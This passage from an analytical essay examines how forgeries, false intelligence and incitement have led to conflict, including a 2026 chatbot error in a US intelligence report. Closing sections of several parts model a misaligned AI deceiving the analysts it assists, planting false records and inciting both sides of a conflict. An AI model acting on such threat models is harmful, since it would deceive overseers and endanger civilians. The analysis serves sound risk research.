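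Three days later Pakistan's actual defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". The next day Israel's defence ministry called the report entirely false, and Asif later deleted his tweet. In The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*, a retired Pakistani ambassador complained that Asif had not verified the source and should have consulted the foreign ministry. The Express Tribune later reported that an analyst at the security company FireEye had tied the website to an Iranian influence operation.

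The two countries were not in a crisis, and Asif could not have ordered a strike alone. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* warns that a similar mistake during a real crisis might have been much more dangerous. The case is fairly good evidence that a careless forgery can fool a senior official of a nuclear state, but weak evidence that a forgery can start a war.

### What made them matter

Four things seem to help a forgery: people trust the channel, the content fits what they already believe, somebody powerful wants to use it, and the denial comes late. The timings below are mainly relevant to the denial.

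| Case | Reply from the accused | What followed publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ems | The ambassador's own account reached the public too late | Mobilisation the same day, war after 5 days |
| Zinoviev | Denial after 1 day | Election after 4 days |
| Zimmermann | Confirmation after 2 days | War after 36 days |
| Qatar | Denial within 45 minutes, by Qatar's account | Ties cut after 12 days |
| Pakistan | Denial after 4 days, 1 day after the tweet | Nuclear warning after 3 days |

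A quick denial helps less than one might expect. Qatar replied within the hour and Zinoviev the next day, but neither reply did much good, because a guilty party would have said the same thing. Neither had someone their accusers trusted who could confirm the denial. Israel's denial did settle the Pakistani case, but nobody in Pakistan stood to gain from the threat being believed.

A trusted channel helps a forgery more than convincing wording does. The quotations in Qatar looked like a confession because they appeared on the accused government's own site. The Foreign Office's protest did more to make the Zinoviev letter believable than anything in its wording. AWD News is an exception, since it had almost no reputation and still fooled a minister. But it fooled him only briefly, and he doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone else in his government to act.

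All five messages suited what their readers believed, so this condition cannot explain why some mattered more than others. It does help explain who believed them. *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram* contrasts the papers that called the telegram a British fake with the Los Angeles Times, which wrote that "We are virtually at war today". But the lies people are most likely to believe are often too small to change anything, because they repeat what people already think. In the bargaining model, only a change in beliefs, costs or politics can turn a settlement into a war, and a Frenchman who was sure in June 1870 that Prussia meant to humiliate his country learned little from the dispatch.

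The cases differ most clearly in whether somebody powerful wanted to use the message. Bismarck, the Mail's editor, the British government and Qatar's rivals all wanted to use theirs, while nobody wanted a nuclear quarrel between Israel and Pakistan, and the AWD story soon faded. The forged papers on uranium from Niger also suited an American government that was already making its case against Iraq. But people who want to use a forgery usually already wanted the outcome, so the forgeries that seem to succeed tend to be pretexts, which is a reason to keep the estimate of $W$ low. Five famous cases cannot prove a rule, though, and the record of forgeries is probably as incomplete as the record of staged attacks.

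### What generative AI changes

Generative AI helps most with tailoring a message to its readers. Whoever wrote the AWD story named the wrong minister, a mistake that a language model with access to the news would be unlikely to make. The model could also write the story in Urdu, in the style of a newspaper that Asif read. Bismarck needed a genuine telegram to edit, but a model given enough of an official's old messages can write a new one in the same tone, as Feldman and colleagues did with the Enron email. It can also write the supporting letters and memos that a suspicious reader would look for next. Deepfakes add leaders' faces and voices to forgeries that used to be only text.

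The ability to write a convincing fake doesn't give a forger access to a trusted channel. Even the best imitation of Qatar's emir would have achieved little on an unknown website, so whoever planted the quotations had to break into the news agency first. An AI might manage that too, but hacking takes different skills from writing and leaves different traces. If fakes become easy to make, the channel may matter even more, because readers who can't judge a document by its look have to ask where it came from. American officials had to do this with the Zimmermann telegram in 1917, and they could check it against the telegraph company's copy.

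AI fakes probably make denials weaker evidence of innocence. Today Zimmermann could call his telegram an AI fake and many people would believe him, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. An innocent government has more trouble clearing itself, because its rivals can dismiss genuine recordings and logs as easily as its denials.

AI can forge a document, but it does not supply a politician like Bismarck to use it. A system could read thousands of speeches and guess which minister would welcome a forged insult, but that minister would still have to persuade his colleagues, some of whom would want peace, and answer for the forgery if it was discovered. A system that leaders already consult might have more influence on their decision. In 1870 the French ministers had accepted a conference even after the Ems dispatch appeared, and it took two people the emperor trusted to change his mind.

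## Tracing how false intelligence reaches a decision to use force

A false report can start a war only if it reaches somebody who can order force, and it normally passes through several people first. One person collects it, another translates or summarises it, an analyst interprets it, and a senior official presents it to a commander or a president. Any of them could stop it. In the two best-documented failures, over Vietnam in 1964 and Iraq in 2003, some people in the chain had doubts, but leaders still ordered the use of force.

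### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later an American listening post warned the Maddox that another attack might be coming. The Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, fired at radar contacts in darkness and bad weather while sonar operators reported more than 20 torpedoes, but almost certainly no North Vietnamese boats were there.

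Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, soon cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. He later added that he was still sure the first contact had been a real ambush, which made his warning easier to set aside. James Stockdale, a navy pilot, flew over the ships looking for targets and saw no boats.

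That afternoon in Washington the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five reasons to believe in the attack:

- the Turner Joy had come under automatic-weapons fire;
- one of the destroyers had seen the lights of a boat;
- an intercepted message said that a North Vietnamese boat had fired at American aircraft;
- an intercepted message said that North Vietnam had "sacrificed" two boats;
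- Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, had concluded that the attack was real.

The third and fourth reasons both came from intercepts, and Sharp had also been reading intercepts when he made up his mind. Much of the list rested on the work of the same few translators and analysts, though it looked like five separate confirmations.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later reviewed its files. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, he concluded that the North Vietnamese navy did nothing that night except salvage two of the boats damaged on 2 August. The message about the "sacrificed" boats appeared to combine two separate intercepts. A navy listening station had translated the crucial phrase as two "comrades", which would fit men killed in the earlier fight, while the NSA's version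 said two ships. The original Vietnamese text is missing. The agency's reports also left out most of the intercepts that suggested there had been no attack. Hanyok thought the first misreading was honest, but that people in the middle ranks of the agency quickly noticed it and skewed the evidence to hide it.

Nobody outside that group compared the summaries with the original intercepts before the bombers left. President Johnson announced air strikes on television shortly before midnight, about thirteen hours after the first reports of fighting. Three days later Congress gave him broad authority to use force. Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001, and the NSA released it to the public in 2005.

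The false report clearly caused those air strikes. Whether it caused the wider war is less clear, because officials had drafted a congressional resolution and target lists months earlier. Without the intercepts, Johnson would have had no occasion to act in August, but he might well have found another.

### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that Iraq used to make biological weapons. The Germans gave him the codename Curveball and passed nearly a hundred reports of his claims to American military intelligence. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and a presidential commission found in 2005 that this judgement had rested almost entirely on his claims. He admitted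 in 2011 that he had made the laboratories up.

No American intelligence officer questioned Curveball before the war. The Germans refused direct access, saying among other things that he disliked Americans. An American doctor working for the Defense Department did meet him in 2000 to take a blood sample. The doctor noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover, and began to worry about relying on him. In 2002 a German official told Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, that Curveball might be a fabricator.

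Curveball said the trucks drove in and out of a building at Djerf al Nadaf, but satellite pictures showed a wall where they would have had to pass. Analysts supposed the wall was temporary or meant to deceive. United Nations inspectors visited in February 2003 and found that it was solid.

The doubts did not stop the claim mainly because the doubters and the believers had different jobs. Officers who ran agents, like Drumheller, thought about whether the man was honest, while weapons analysts thought about whether his story made technical sense. It did, because he was an engineer who knew what such a plant would need, and the analysts won the argument. Drumheller says he warned the CIA's leaders again just before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, but the leaders do not remember it.

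Powell told the council that he had four sources. One of the three besides Curveball was a defector whom American military intelligence had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier, in a notice that nobody linked to the speech. The doctor saw a draft of the speech and wrote to a CIA colleague about his worries. The colleague replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

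### The Niger documents

Forged papers supplied the claim that Iraq was trying to buy 500 tonnes of uranium a year from Niger. The CIA first learned of their contents in 2001 and 2002 through a foreign intelligence service's reports, which did not include the papers themselves. An Italian journalist obtained copies and gave them to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau soon suspected a hoax, partly because one of the accompanying papers described an absurd alliance between several unfriendly states.

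That October the CIA had the uranium claim taken out of a speech by President George W. Bush. It came back in his State of the Union address in January 2003, this time credited to the British government. The attribution let the White House repeat the claim without vouching for it. (A British inquiry in 2004 judged the British claim well founded, since it rested on other intelligence.)

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, received the papers in February 2003 and found that they were forged, using little more than an internet search. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency told the Security Council on 7 March that the papers were not authentic, and the invasion began thirteen days later. Nobody has established for certain who forged them.

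The forger made mistakes that a careful clerk could have caught, but the CIA missed them for more than a year because it was reading a summary of the papers. A summary leaves out the letterhead, signature and date, where forgers slip up most often.

### Whether the intelligence caused the war or served it

If the Bush administration had already settled on war, Curveball and the Niger papers were useful to it but not decisive. Paul Pillar, then the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had reached on other grounds. A British record of a July 2002 meeting supports him. In it, the head of British foreign intelligence says that facts were being fitted to the policy in Washington. Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought that more cautious estimates would probably not have prevented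 the war.

The historian Melvyn Leffler disagrees with part of this. In *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), which draws on interviews with many of the officials involved, he argues that Bush feared another attack after September 2001, sincerely believed that Iraq had dangerous weapons, and decided on war later than his critics suppose. If he is right, the general belief in Iraqi weapons did matter. But nearly every Western intelligence service held that belief before Curveball's reports became important, largely because Iraq had hidden such weapons in the early 1990s.

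The two fabrications probably affected public support for the war, and perhaps some votes in Congress, more than the decision itself. Their effect on the decision depends partly on Bush's state of mind, which cannot be established from documents. The lesson for judging a future forgery is that the officials who wanted war had no reason to have the evidence checked again, and those who had doubts lacked the authority to demand another check.

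### Two false warnings that people caught

Just before 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at the American missile-warning centre in Colorado falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the nuclear bomber and missile forces. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

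The officers on duty contacted the satellite and radar stations that would have detected the missiles, and none had seen any. After about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. Data meant for a test or exercise had somehow got into the live warning system, and the air force later moved such testing to a separate site. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain that such an error was extremely dangerous.

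The three screens, each in a different place, agreed because they all showed the same computer's output. It helped that the officers checked the instruments themselves, which had recorded nothing.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when its satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service. Colleagues watching the satellite images could not see a launch. Ground radar had not detected anything either, but this was not yet evidence against a launch, because missiles would have taken several more minutes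 to rise above its horizon. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from sure. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would have had their own doubts and the radar data to consider, so the story is overstated when, as sometimes happens, it credits him alone with preventing a nuclear war.

The officers in both cases had to judge warnings that nobody had designed to fool them. A forger who knew what they looked for might show them a more plausible number of missiles. It would be much harder to make satellites and radars of different designs, which report through different channels, show the same false attack at the right moment.

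### The chatbot and the Chinese ship, 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published the most recent case on 18 September, for CNN. Their sources are unnamed. Ynetnews gives the fullest retelling:

1. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
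2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put it into a chatbot. The system combined public information with secret intercepts held by the government and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
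5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the boarding off.

Several parts of this account are thinly supported. Ynetnews attributes the boarding preparations to four people, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* say that two of CNN's sources described the armed personnel. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. It is also not public what made the officials take a second look, which is the detail that would be most useful for preventing another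 case.

The military has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the Hawaii headquarters did not answer CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond.

Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, all senior Democrats on committees that oversee defence or intelligence, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on the press reports and adds no evidence of its own. Two members of the House of Representatives have since cited the episode in requesting a White House briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In China's state-run Global Times, *False AI-generated US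 intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes a Fudan University academic on the danger of putting speed before verification.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and China was furious, but the two countries did not come close to fighting. It would have been more dangerous for armed Americans to board a ship by force during a regional war than to carry out an inspection that China had agreed to, but both governments would still have had several chances to stop before a war.

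### Where a deliberate lie could enter

The chatbot made a familiar error, stating a false finding as confidently as a true one. Nobody has suggested that anyone planted the finding, and there is no sign that the chatbot was pursuing a goal, but a deliberate fabrication could follow the same route.

The cargo claim looked more reliable at each step, although nobody had added evidence. It began as a chatbot's reading of a ship's manifest, then became a report in the form that commanders are used to trusting. By the time aircraft took off, the people planning the boarding were presumably thinking about the crew and how they might resist, not about the manifest. The Niger claim had gained credibility in the same way when officials attributed it to the British government.

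A fabricator could interfere at more than one point on that route. The chatbot drew partly on public information, which outsiders can write. A hostile state, or a misaligned system elsewhere, might plant false shipping records or news stories in the hope that an official tool would pick them up. The tool itself could also be the source of the lie. A misaligned model working as the analyst's assistant could give a false answer to a trusted person's question, without having to forge a letterhead or steal a password. It would also see which evidence the analyst had and might guess which parts the analyst would check.

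In one respect, the second route worries me less than you might expect, because falsifying a manifest inside the tool doesn't change the original.

Anyone who opens that document can find the lie, and apparently somebody did. To avoid being caught this way, a fabricator would also have to alter the underlying records, in systems that other people use. The Iraq case shows that this protection does little if nobody with authority checks, or if those who check explain away what they find, as the analysts did with the wall.

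We also learn little from one caught error about how many others were missed. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, one source told CNN that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Several officials said AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts tended to trust the tools too readily.

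American officers were already worried about deliberate deception. In August 2026, four weeks before CNN's story, Defense One reported a special operations leader's warning that AI-enabled deception threatened future operations and raised the chances of a large conflict. Officials told the outlet that the information environment had become much less transparent and that AI would make this worse. The warning came from the same branch of the military whose analyst had misread the manifest a few months before. An officer alert to an enemy's fakes may still trust a colleague's report if it comes in the usual format.

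### Rules for intelligence made with AI

The current American policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026). Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, explains that it replaces the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and that its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that AI systems are reliable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that the systems must preserve clear lines of accountability.

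Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing AI governance to prioritizing adoption. The three senators similarly criticize the decision to revoke the older policy. But the older policy was probably still in force when the ship incident happened in the spring, and it did not stop the report from circulating.

The requirements for reliability and control apply to whole systems, so a system that meets them can still give an analyst a wrong answer. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, and that no single set of rules covers how to verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it. Use is also growing fast, with more than 1.3 million defence personnel using the department's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to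 TechRadar.

Since 2007, partly because of the failure over Iraq, American intelligence agencies have required analysts to describe how good their sources are, say how confident they are, and separate evidence from their own inferences. A report that presents a chatbot's inference as a fact about a ship's cargo breaks those standards, whatever the policy on AI. The senators want the standards to ensure that no circulated report contains an AI-generated error, which no rule can guarantee. A more achievable rule would require each report to mark what a model inferred and attach the document behind the inference. That would have let the officers planning the boarding check the manifest before the aircraft left.

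## Measuring whether online incitement causes civil violence

In a civil conflict, a misaligned system could bypass officials and address the public directly, as human inciters do on radio and social media. It is hard to tell how much violence those inciters cause.

People post more hatred where violence is already likely. A murder or a rebel offensive can increase both hateful posts and violence, attacks give people something to post about, and people who hate a group seek out pages that agree with them. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* points out that users choose much of what they see, so comparing heavy and light users may only show who chose to be a heavy user. Researchers therefore look for things that affect how much incitement reaches people but are unrelated to how much those people already hated their neighbours,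 and have used hills, broken internet connections and random draws.

### Radio in Rwanda

Hutu extremists close to the government set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in July 1993 and quickly became Rwanda's most popular station. During the 1994 genocide, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died, its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and described killing them as self-defence.

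Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate what the station added. From the position and power of its two transmitters and a detailed height map, he calculated what share of each village could receive the signal. Two neighbouring villages might differ only because a hill stood between one of them and the mast. He then compared reception with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes in 1,065 villages. In simplified form, his equation is

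$$\log h = \beta r + \text{controls} + \text{commune effects}$$

Here $h$ is the number of people prosecuted in a village and $r$ is the share of the village with reception, from 0 to 1. The controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter. With the commune effects, he compares villages only with others in the same commune, a small administrative district. His estimate of $\beta$ is between 0.48 and 0.53, so a village with full reception had about 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than one with none.

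Few villages were at either extreme of reception, and a more typical difference was associated with 12 or 13 per cent more prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to the station, roughly a tenth of the total. He estimates that these included 6,000 extra militia members through direct exposure and 16,000 through the exposure of neighbouring villages within about ten kilometres. Together they make up about 29 per cent of all militia members prosecuted, whereas the station accounts for about 7 per cent of the ordinary civilians prosecuted. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who heard the broadcasts and then went to recruit people face to face.

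Places with better RTLM reception might also have differed in other ways that explain the violence, such as wealth or access to news. Yanagizawa-Drott found no similar effect on violence from Radio Rwanda, the government station, which was much less extreme. He also checked the court records against a survey of about 2,400 households, in which mothers reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM's reception was better. The difference was mainly among sons, which is consistent with the killers' known targeting of males.

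However, he had no data on who listened, and only about a third of households owned a radio. FIRE, an American free-speech group, describes an article that questions on these grounds whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the genocide. The objection is fair, but if hardly anybody listened, it is hard to see why prosecutions correlated with RTLM's signal and not Radio Rwanda's. A more important weakness for judging the harm is that the 51,000 figure counts perpetrators, not deaths. Some of those prosecuted had killed many people, and others had killed nobody.

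The political scientist Scott Straus, the best-known sceptic, rejects the common belief that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined who could hear the station, when violence began, what the presenters said, and what perpetrators told him in interviews. In the 2019 version he accepts that broadcasts instigated certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital, but calls radio's effects marginal and conditional.

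Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than this suggests. If the station accounts for a tenth of the perpetrators, other causes account for the rest. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* adds that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot refute Straus's main claim, that the broadcasts mattered only because violence surrounded them. All the villages in the comparison were in a country whose army and government were already organising the killing.

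RTLM might also have led people who felt no hatred to take part in the violence. By April 1994 it was in effect the new government's voice, and listeners learned from it that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. They also learned that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was credible, since militias and soldiers did kill thousands of moderate Hutus.

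### Attacks on refugees in Germany and minorities in Russia

In 2015 and 2016, Germany had a working police force and no militias, and about a million refugees had just arrived. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, collected 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from graffiti to arson, across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. They measured how heated the national mood on Facebook was each week by counting posts about refugees on the page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), and estimated how many people in each municipality used the page.

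In heated weeks, attacks rose more in places with many users of the AfD's Facebook page. Between two cities that differed in user numbers as much as Bochum and Hannover, the extra rise from a quiet week to a heated one was about 35 per cent of the average attack rate. The AfD's vote share didn't predict such a rise. Müller and Schwarz also measured general Facebook use by counting local followers of Nutella's German page, since people of all kinds like Nutella, and found the same pattern.

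A hidden difference between the cities could still explain these results, so the researchers also looked at outages. During local internet outages, attacks no longer rose with the national mood and were about 70 per cent lower on average. Facebook's eight nationwide outages had a similar effect.

The outage result is weaker than it sounds, because anti-refugee attacks are rare in any one place and week. Müller and Schwarz identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe outage in a given week. At the average rate, those cases would include only about two attacks in total, so the finding depends on a handful of expected attacks not happening. To check whether the result was due to chance, they assigned 313 imaginary outages at random 500 times, and the real outages gave a stronger result than 97 per cent of the imaginary sets. The finding also holds under a looser definition of an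 outage that covers more than 1,200 cases, but the expected number of attacks is still only about eight.

The comparison between cities rests on far more data but is less clearly causal. Müller and Schwarz think social media spreads hostility that has other sources, and they do not claim that it creates such crimes "out of thin air". In the version published in 2021, they add that right-wing posts use narrower and more loaded language than news reports do.

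Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, found a cleverer source of variation in social media use in Russia. Pavel Durov founded the social network VK in 2006 while he was a student at St Petersburg State University, and his first users were largely fellow students. People in those students' home towns joined VK earlier and in larger numbers. Towns that had sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore ended up with more VK users than towns that had sent students slightly before or after him, for reasons unrelated to ethnic hatred.

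More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before VK existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests the network helped like-minded people find one another. The main weakness is that the method depends on a long chain from a student's home town to a beating years later. Any other way those students affected their towns would distort the result.

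### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers randomly assign what people see. They can't ethically expose people to incitement to see whether a riot follows, so they measure attitudes instead, usually after asking volunteers to stop using a platform for a while.

In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks fought a war in the 1990s. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and randomly assigned 556 of them either to stay on Facebook or to leave it for the week around 11 July 2019, when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide and arguments about the war are most bitter. They had predicted that people who left would feel friendlier towards the other ethnic groups,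 but those people felt less friendly than those who stayed.

One explanation is that some participants met the other groups only on Facebook. The effect was concentrated among people living in ethnically uniform areas, whose offline friends were probably much like themselves. Ašimović and her colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the surprising result, which makes it more likely to be a fluke. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect, though the difference between people with mixed and uniform circles of friends reappeared in one part of the sample. A week is also a short time, and feeling less warmly towards Serbs is very different from attacking them.

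The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta gave academics access to its data and let them change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason et al., 2024) covers nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users, some of whom left the platform for six weeks before the vote. Those who left hardly differed from those who stayed in their dislike of the other party, their views on issues or their trust in the election. Related experiments that replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, or cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also left attitudes almost unchanged.

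Some critics distrust the results because Meta helped to run the studies. Michael Wagner, an independent observer, considered the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also had emergency measures against misinformation in force around the election, so the people who stayed on Facebook may have seen a milder version of the platform than usual, which would make leaving matter less.

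A more recent experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find a change. They built a browser extension that reordered posts on X during the 2024 American campaign, without the company's help. Over ten days, volunteers who saw fewer posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic rules warmed to that party by about two points on a hundred-point scale, and those who saw more cooled by about the same amount. These shifts are small, but the extension changed only exposure to hostile posts. Leaving Facebook also removes family updates, sports and news, and the effects of these different losses may cancel out.

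Nobody seems to have measured whether incitement written by AI increases violence. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, people spread a false name for the killer along with AI-made anti-migrant pictures, and crowds attacked hotels that housed asylum seekers. No study has separated the effect of the pictures from the effects of the murders, the rumour and the rioters' existing views.

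### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The killings most often blamed on social media happened where nobody was running an experiment. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an assault on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission estimated that at least 10,000 people died.

In March 2018 the chairman of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar said that social media had played a "determining role" there. *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), notes that even the investigators acknowledged they did not fully understand how it had played that role. The mission's full report that September was more careful, describing Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and calling for an independent examination of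 how far posts had led to violence. Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding from Meta's internal documents and interviews with Rohingya refugees that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hateful posts and that Meta had substantially contributed to the atrocities.

Amnesty's evidence is good on what Meta knew and what its system recommended. It can't show how many fewer people would have died without Facebook, because soldiers acting under orders did most of the killing, and their commanders had planned for it. IGCC also reports a 2018 survey of 4,280 people from all of Myanmar's states and regions, which compared how tolerant Facebook users and non-users were. Its results undermine the idea that Facebook was the main source of intolerance. But the comparison has the same weakness as other observational studies, since Facebook users chose to join, and attitudes in the whole population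 are a poor guide to those of a few thousand soldiers and villagers.

An episode in Myanmar closely resembles what a misaligned AI might attempt. In September 2017, some Facebook messages warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack, and others warned Muslims of an imminent Buddhist attack. The New York Times reported a year later that Myanmar's military intelligence had spread both warnings, apparently so that each side would want the army's protection. Civil society groups in Myanmar said the messages caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents. The messages did not cause a massacre, although the country had just seen several.

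The best-known case from Ethiopia's 2020–2022 war over the northern region of Tigray is the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor who lived in Bahir Dar, in the neighbouring Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook posts gave his name and picture and accused him of aiding the rebels. His son Abrham asked Facebook to remove them. On 3 November gunmen followed Meareg home and shot him.

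Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi, where contractors moderated content for much of Africa, together with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty researcher, and a Kenyan legal group. They want Meta to change its algorithm and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case. The ruling did not decide whether Facebook caused the death.

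The link between the posts and the murder is plausible, since the posts identified a man whom the gunmen then found, but it isn't proven, because neighbours and colleagues could have identified him too. Much of the war's worst violence didn't depend on Facebook. The authorities cut off Tigray's internet and telephones when the fighting began in November 2020, and later that month Eritrean soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in the Tigrayan city of Axum.

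### How small averages and massacres fit together

An experiment can correctly find almost no change in average attitudes and still miss a rise in the number of people willing to join an attack. Suppose that hostility follows a bell curve and that only people at least four standard deviations above the average, about 3 in 100,000, would join one. If incitement raised everyone's hostility by a twentieth of a standard deviation, that number would rise by about 23 per cent. A study as small as the Bosnian one could not detect such a small shift in the average.

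Mobs magnify small differences further. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a hundred people in a square. One will break a window without any encouragement, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to a person who needs to see ninety-nine. All hundred end up rioting. But if the person who needed one example is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical on average, so a survey of their attitudes would find no meaningful difference.

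Experiments on individuals also miss effects that spread through a community. A volunteer who gives up Facebook for six weeks will still hear from his neighbours what they read there. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates for radio broadcasts in Rwanda suggest that this spread can be the larger part of the effect, since most of the extra militia members joined because of spillovers between nearby villages. An experiment that asked scattered individuals to switch off their radios in 1994 would have missed these spillovers.

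Context matters at least as much. Most Americans in 2020 had no militia to join and good reason to expect arrest if they attacked a neighbour. Incitement had a larger effect in Russian cities with strong nationalist feeling than in other Russian cities, and the Rwandan figure comes from a genocide already under way. The evidence that incitement can inflame an existing conflict is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can provoke one among people who were getting along.

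### What an AI could add where people already incite

Hatred was already plentiful in Rwanda, Myanmar and Ethiopia, and the people inciting violence had followers, knew the local quarrels and often held office. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the radio station RTLM accounted for about a tenth of the perpetrators in Rwanda, even with state backing and few rivals for its audience. An AI posting anonymously would probably account for a smaller share, even if AI systems prove more persuasive than people.

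A misaligned AI would also lack the official backing that made RTLM worth obeying. It could imitate a minister who promises that nobody will go to prison, but people would find out within days whether the police were making arrests. It also couldn't knock on doors, as the recruiters did in Rwanda. It might message militia leaders and leave the recruiting to them, but that again assumes that there are militias.

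An AI could, however, do much of the work that inciters now do by hand. Posts like the ones about Meareg Amare require somebody to pick a target, find his picture and write an accusation that locals will believe. An AI could do this for every mixed town in a country at once, in languages that few of a platform's moderators can read. The Russian evidence suggests another use, introducing violent people to one another, and neither use requires the AI to change anybody's mind.

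An AI that took no side could also incite both, which most human inciters would not want to do. Hutu extremists did not want to frighten Tutsis into arming themselves. Myanmar's intelligence officers did frighten both sides, but they had to live with the result and had an army to contain it. An AI that only wanted the fighting to continue could keep sending each side true and false reports of what the other had done, and human inciters on both sides would spread them under their own names.

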